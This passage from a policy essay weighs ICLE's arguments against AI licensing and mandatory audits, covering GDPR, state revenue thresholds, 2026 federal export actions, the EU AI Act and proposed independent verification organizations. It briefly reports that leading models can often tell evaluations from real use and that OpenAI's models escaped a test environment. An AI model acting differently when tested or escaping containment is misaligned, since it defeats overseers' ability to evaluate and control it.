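The best evidence on entry comes from outside AI. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, imposed new duties on almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that half as many new apps entered in the following quarters. Using an economic model, they estimated that the law would reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. That estimate does not count any gain in privacy.

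In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect. A week afterwards, the websites were using 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small companies, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect on advertising companies lasted.

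These results support ICLE's prediction that broad compliance duties can keep out small companies and help large ones, but how far they apply to AI licensing is less certain. GDPR limits the use of personal data, which many apps and advertisers depended on for revenue, so some may have left because the law restricted their business rather than because compliance was expensive. The app study also relies largely on comparing the store before and after the law, so other changes at the time may explain part of the drop. Most importantly, GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, whereas Altman's license would have applied only above a threshold.

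### Revenue thresholds

California and New York have passed AI laws that use revenue thresholds to spare small developers and do not require a license. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, reserves its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, for frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

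Exempting companies below a revenue threshold shifts the disadvantage from new entrants to incumbents. A $1 million compliance cost is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company above the threshold, and an exempt competitor pays nothing. In the per-unit example, the incumbent's costs would still rise by $1.50, but it could not pass the increase on without losing customers to exempt rivals, whose costs would not rise. A post archived by the newsletter The Code, apparently by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this argument. It calls companies below the SB 53 threshold completely exempt and describes Anthropic's proposals as designed to slow frontier companies while favoring smaller competitors. In fact, a smaller company that trains a model with enough computing power must still publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but few new entrants train models that large.

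ICLE could answer that a later legislature might lower the threshold and that inflation will bring more companies above it. Large customers might also expect exempt suppliers to meet the same standards. A company approaching the $500 million threshold might sell itself to a larger one to avoid the new duties, although a cost of 0.2% of revenue is a poor reason to sell.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory can build a very capable model before it sells anything. If a license is meant to prevent irreversible harm, the agency cannot exempt that laboratory just because it is small, and would have to use a capability threshold, as Altman suggested. The license would then apply to the kind of newcomer ICLE wanted to protect, one that matches the leaders with far less money. ICLE's concern about entry is therefore more serious for licensing than for the state laws,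 which can exempt small companies.

Regulating products rather than models does not necessarily cost newcomers less. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on the uses of AI can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often much more so. A startup that sells one assistant to several industries may have to satisfy a regulator in each. Far more startups build products on existing models than train frontier models, and some of those building products might be better off if model developers carried more of the burden.

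### Licensing without a licensing law

Congress never created the agency Altman proposed, but by the summer of 2026 the federal government was deciding who could use some of the most powerful American models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order directed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and design a process through which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Just Security adds that the order could not have imposed a permit system anyway, because it invoked no statute that would allow one.

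The government also had export-control law, which the Commerce Department used ten days after the order to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One of them was Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which the government had banned foreigners from using, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had agreed, under pressure from the administration, to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organizations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", as RANE reported in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

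Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the restriction on OpenAI as a sign that the government was not simply singling out Anthropic. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* took a similar view of the system in October. The rules remain unclear. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

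This episode supports some of ICLE's objections. Officials did hold up products, and RANE's analysts warned that Chinese competitors would benefit. But the restrictions fell on two of the leading companies rather than on the newcomers ICLE feared Altman's proposal would hurt. OpenAI also seemed to have lost interest in strict oversight well before then, even though licensing might have protected its position. By May 2025 Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025).

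ICLE compared a licensing agency with courts and sector regulators applying existing law. In 2026, the alternative in practice was officials using export powers case by case. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer called this the worst version of licensing, "arbitrary" and after the fact, and suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of Claude. A licensing statute could have required published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Companies would still have faced political pressure, but they could have gone to court to enforce those rules.

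### Stout's alternative

In *You Can’t Export-Control the Future*, published on ICLE's blog, Truth on the Market, Stout criticized the June order for focusing on the capabilities of frontier models. Stout also argued that current policy blurs the line between national security and "incumbent protection". Stout would rather govern the points where people gain access to models, such as cloud services and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another.

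*Open Models, Closed Minds* extends ICLE's 2023 argument about competition to open-weight models. Stout argues that banning Chinese ones would give a few American companies "a legally protected moat". The argument is more convincing here than against Altman's proposal, because a ban would remove the free alternatives that limit what the leading companies can charge. Stout also doubts that export controls work for long. A study of American controls on China from 2007 found that they reduced imports of the targeted goods at first, but also led the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers to spend more on research and file more patents.

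Instead, Stout wants the companies that provide access to models to detect and stop abuse, since they can see payments, new accounts and patterns of use long before a regulator can. Anthropic, for example, found that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Stout also considers identity checks like those at banks for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, but does not fully endorse them (*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, 2026).

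This approach works for models that run on a company's own servers, but not when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, because no provider is monitoring its use. Stout's answer is to spread defensive AI as widely as possible, including through open models. That may be enough against phishing and many software attacks, where defenders can fix the weaknesses attackers find. It is much less reassuring against biological weapons, because a warning does not make anyone immune. Identity checks would also add compliance costs for every company that offers access to a model, and by ICLE's own reasoning, they would burden the smallest companies most.

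### Slowing down together

In 2026 some leading developers looked for a way to limit the race themselves. According to a June article in Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Amodei later proposed to "pace the frontier". In *Tap Your Own Brakes*, Stout accepted that individual labs might have good reasons to slow down, but saw an antitrust question as soon as they all did so together.

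Plaintiffs in a lawsuit claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging".

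Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One doubted that the law allows courts to excuse a loss of competition on safety grounds. Another thought that the developers' incentives called for ex ante regulation of AI instead.

The Pennington case helps explain why the choice between private agreement and public regulation matters. In that case, which also involved a dispute over wages, the Supreme Court held that companies may lobby officials together without breaking antitrust law, even if they hope to eliminate competitors. AI companies are therefore free to ask jointly for a licensing law, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree among themselves to slow down. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, doubts that enforcement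 after harm is enough. He argues that if it were, it would be hard to explain why so many organizations set standards in advance for things like buildings and electrical products.

Under Stout's position, any company that slows down does so alone. This avoids both a cartel and a licensing agency, but the company risks losing customers to competitors that don't slow down. Anthropic is willing to pause only if the others do too.

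## Mandatory audits and the demand for explanations

Audits were one of NTIA's main subjects, but ICLE's comments have no section on them. Readers have to piece together ICLE's position from passages on public consultation, European law and the difficulty of explaining how AI models work.

NTIA had suggested that the most useful audits would cover more than technical performance, including, for example, whether developers had meaningfully consulted the people their system affects. Stout and colleagues replied that consulting everyone a technology might affect was unlikely to help design any regulatory system except a ban. But NTIA was asking about consultation on the design of a particular AI system, which is a much smaller task. For example, a hospital that wants nurse-scheduling software can consult its nurses. ICLE's doubt is more reasonable for a general-purpose model, which may affect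 almost anyone.

ICLE also quoted two NTIA passages about audits while arguing about other things. In one, the NTIA warns that an audit with too narrow a scope can create false assurance. The other describes how responsibility splits between a developer and its customer. A developer that trains a tool on a customer's data may not know how the customer collected it, and the customer may use the tool in ways the developer never intended. The auditor then has to decide whose data, models and decisions to examine. Suppose an auditor finds that a hiring model scores men and women equally well on the developer's test data. An employer could still combine the scores with its own criteria and reject more women, and the developer's audit would not cover those decisions. This is a good reason to publish an audit's scope, and sometimes to audit the customer too.

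### The EU AI Act

ICLE criticized mandatory assessment most directly when discussing the EU AI Act, which was still a draft in June 2023. The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It would ban some uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones and put lighter transparency duties on others. High-risk systems would need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements. Stout and colleagues called the approach a "hodge-podge" and doubted that a few abstract categories could capture the risks of so many technologies.

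They objected especially to an amendment that, they said, would require an assessment if a high-risk system learned something its developers had not expected. They argued that unexpected discoveries are one of AI's main strengths, and that treating them as inherently risky would discourage innovation. But what a system unexpectedly learns can also be a flaw. John Zech and colleagues found in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018) that such models could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and often did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data.

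The Act became law in 2024 with a narrower version of the reassessment rule. A provider must repeat the assessment only if an unplanned change affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes planned for in the first assessment are exempt, much like pre-approved updates to American medical devices. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so ICLE's main European example was mostly a duty of self-assessment, not an outside audit.

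Legislators also softened several other provisions that ICLE had criticized:

- The final definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, and the Act puts almost no duties on low-risk AI such as spam filters.
- The ban on predictive policing covers predictions about a person based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still forecast where crimes will happen.
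- ICLE had asked whether police might need facial recognition to find lost children or trafficking victims. The Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places but allows it, under conditions, for those searches.
- ICLE feared that the EU would essentially ban open-source access to generative models. The Act instead exempts many open-source models from some of its documentation duties.
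- Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but other companies that use AI do not have to.

The EU AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were originally due on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. Any law that requires assessments has this problem if it takes effect before experts have agreed on what to assess.

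### Explaining a model and testing it

NTIA's notice listed "explainable and interpretable" among the properties of trustworthy AI, and ICLE urged the agency to resist the idea. Modern AI models find statistical patterns in vast amounts of data, and even their developers often cannot say why a model produced a particular output. Stout and colleagues argued that a strict transparency duty could therefore make advanced machine learning illegal in practice. They added that users are often content with a "black box" if it is consistently accurate, and that a convincing but wrong explanation can give them false confidence. If regulators insisted on more transparency, ICLE preferred disclosure of a system's inputs, its development and the guidelines its developers followed, though it suspected that even this would do little to explain the outputs.

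ICLE was right that nobody could fully explain a large model in 2023, and researchers still cannot. But an auditor can measure what a system does without explaining how it works. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested companies' facial recognition software since 2002 by running it on photographs of known people and counting the mistakes. As Goodman notes, these tests have revealed differences in accuracy by race and gender. Drug regulators work similarly. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it helps, although scientists still debate how.

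Testing has limits, especially for rare failures. If an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that answers ten million requests a day would fail about 10,000 times a day. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. That assumption is unsafe because Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell tests from real use. Auditors would benefit from better ways to look inside a model, even if most consumers would not.

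ICLE's point about satisfied users also leaves out people who never chose the product. When a bank uses AI to decide on loans, the bank is the user, and an applicant it turns down has good reason to ask why. American law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and using an algorithm does not excuse them. A lender can do this without explaining the whole model. It can rerun the application with one fact changed and find, for example, that the applicant would have qualified with $5,000 less debt. The EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but the explanation has to cover only the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. ICLE's warning that transparency rules could outlaw machine learning does not apply to duties like these.

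ICLE's fallback recommendation of openness about inputs is in some tension with its warning that making companies disclose their training data could expose trade secrets. An outside auditor bound by confidentiality could reduce this conflict by reading the company's records without publishing them. ICLE also accepted that the AI component matters in diagnosing what went wrong. Diagnosis is much easier if the developer kept good records before the failure, and an audit could check whether it was keeping them.

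### NTIA's advice and what became of it

Many commenters wanted more than voluntary checks. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of labor unions, considered voluntary evaluation insufficient. GovAI, a research organization, wanted outside audits of foundation models (large models that other products build on) before and after release. Another commenter said that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest."

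Business groups mostly opposed mandatory outside audits. TechNet, a technology trade association, called them premature, and others said there were too few accepted standards and qualified auditors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology center estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group replied that this was small compared with the cost of developing a system. BSA, a software trade group, supported mandatory internal assessments for high-risk AI but not publishing them, which it thought would make companies less thorough.

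In the March 2024 report, Goodman recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems "as needed", in some cases before release. She accepted that there might not be enough auditors for every high-risk system and that some requirements might have to wait, but she expected legal requirements to help the profession grow. She said an audit should check whether a system works as claimed, how well the company has reduced its risks, where the data came from and who oversees the system. It should also check whether the system is explainable enough for people to question its outputs, so NTIA did not follow ICLE's advice on explainability.

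A technical standard can specify how to measure a hiring tool's error rates for different groups, but somebody still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and the report left that difficult problem open. Goodman acknowledged that standards bodies may not be equipped to settle such disputes and that separate legal rules would have to do so. This gives some support to ICLE's doubt that one regulator could find a consensus on contested values across the whole field.

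NTIA's recommendation had no legal force, and it soon lost its political support. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that the report had built on. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, the new administration still supported research on testing and told NIST to help agencies evaluate AI systems, but it did not adopt the idea of mandatory outside audits.

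### Audit laws and voluntary testing

The states and Congress have since returned to mandatory audits for frontier models. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A federal draft published in June had already expanded on the Illinois audit requirement, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The draft's audit and data-sharing rules met some industry resistance, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

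In July, members of both parties introduced a successor to that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require two kinds of audit. One is a yearly outside audit of whether a frontier developer follows its own published safety framework, which would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company could pass this audit by following a weak framework.

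Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to check AI developers against safety goals. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and would also cover models the company uses only in-house. It would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at least every six months. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

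The bill's test for adequate safeguards is close to the cost-benefit analysis ICLE asked for. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These probabilities are hard to estimate. The expected loss from a $1 trillion disaster is $1 billion if its probability is 0.1% and $10 billion if it is 1%, so an auditor who can't distinguish those probabilities could misjudge the expected loss by a factor of ten.

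Connecticut is trying a voluntary version. Its new law, SB 5, is a collection of targeted obligations rather than a single framework for high-risk AI, according to FPF's *SB 5 in Five*. The state may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot program that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. Each applicant must propose its own definition of acceptable risk and ways to measure it, according to *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the April analysis of the bill by the state's legislative research office (OLR). A company that passes can use the result as evidence if a private plaintiff sues over an injury or property damage of the kind the IVO examined. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make required corrections, and it cannot use the evidence against the state's attorney general.

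Some leading companies also voluntarily let outsiders test their models. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research, a safety lab, has tested OpenAI's models before release.

Testing before release can reveal a problem while the company can still fix it. But when testing is voluntary, the company can limit what the evaluators see, so NTIA's warning about narrow audits applies too.

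### Stout's objections to IVOs

Stout criticized the IVO model in May 2026, before the FRONTIER Act's introduction. He saw some appeal in it because it sets goals instead of dictating designs, uses expertise from outside government and, in simulations, seemed to push companies to deal with underlying problems. His first objection was that IVOs need the state to license them, give them access to companies' systems, and let them demand information and withdraw certificates. He concluded that the model reorganizes state oversight around new intermediaries instead of replacing it.

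The FRONTIER Act fits this description because it provides for federal licenses for IVOs and fines for developers of up to $1 million a day. This argument is a good reply to anyone who presents IVOs as an alternative to government, but it is weaker against audits themselves, because the clear, enforceable rules against specific kinds of misuse that Stout would prefer also need the state.

Stout also argued that IVOs examine whole systems, while the danger usually lies in particular capabilities and in who can use them. This criticism applies well to Connecticut's pilot, which covers a broad range of harms, but less well to the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on a few dangers, such as help with making weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. Some of these dangers also depend on how a company runs its models. For example, no customer was involved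 when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July.

For the same reason, Stout's tentative alternative, identity checks for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, would not have prevented that incident. The checks could still help against misuse, but they also depend on evaluation, because somebody has to test which models have the dangerous capabilities before a company can decide which customers to check. An outside auditor could then find out whether the checks work.

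Stout also worried that a small group of licensed verifiers would centralize oversight and slow the spread of defensive AI. The bill's audit provisions reduce this risk because they apply only to the largest developers and do not make them wait for an IVO's approval to release a model.

### Who pays the auditor

Stout's most persuasive objection is that companies pay the verifiers that assess them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling and could take their business to a more generous agency. Weil has the same concern about IVOs. An IVO that depends on repeat business has an incentive to be lenient, and competition between IVOs strengthens that incentive.

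Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke the license of an IVO that is too lenient. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the IVO's technical judgments, and a main reason for using IVOs was that officials supposedly lack that expertise.

The FRONTIER Act tries to limit the problem by barring companies from making an annual auditor's pay depend on the result and requiring the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. An IVO could also lose its license if a model it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the developer would still choose which IVO to hire. The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, with an exception for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

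Under Weil's plan for compulsory liability insurance, insurers would assess developers' safety instead, using their own experts or an outside firm. If an insurer overlooks a 2% annual chance that a developer will cause $1 billion in harm, it undercharges by $20 million a year, whereas an auditor who misses the same risk still collects a fee. The insurer also has a reason to keep monitoring the developer after signing the policy, and can make coverage conditional on fixing problems.

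Advocates of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private certifier that manufacturers pay to test their products and that consumers widely trust. Weil notes that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money if it misjudged electrical equipment. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so buyers want rigorous tests. But the victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack may never have been the developer's customers.

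Insurance works less well for the worst disasters. An insurer that could not pay for a catastrophe has little more at stake than an auditor, so the premium will not reflect the risk. Weil would therefore also make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not cover.

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), argues that the IVO model keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. That is an improvement on companies checking themselves, but it does not settle who pays. Data & Society, a research institute, had suggested to NTIA that auditors should have other sources of funding. Congress could, for example, charge developers a fee and have the Commerce Department assign each one an IVO. Developers would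 still bear the cost, but they could no longer choose a lenient verifier.
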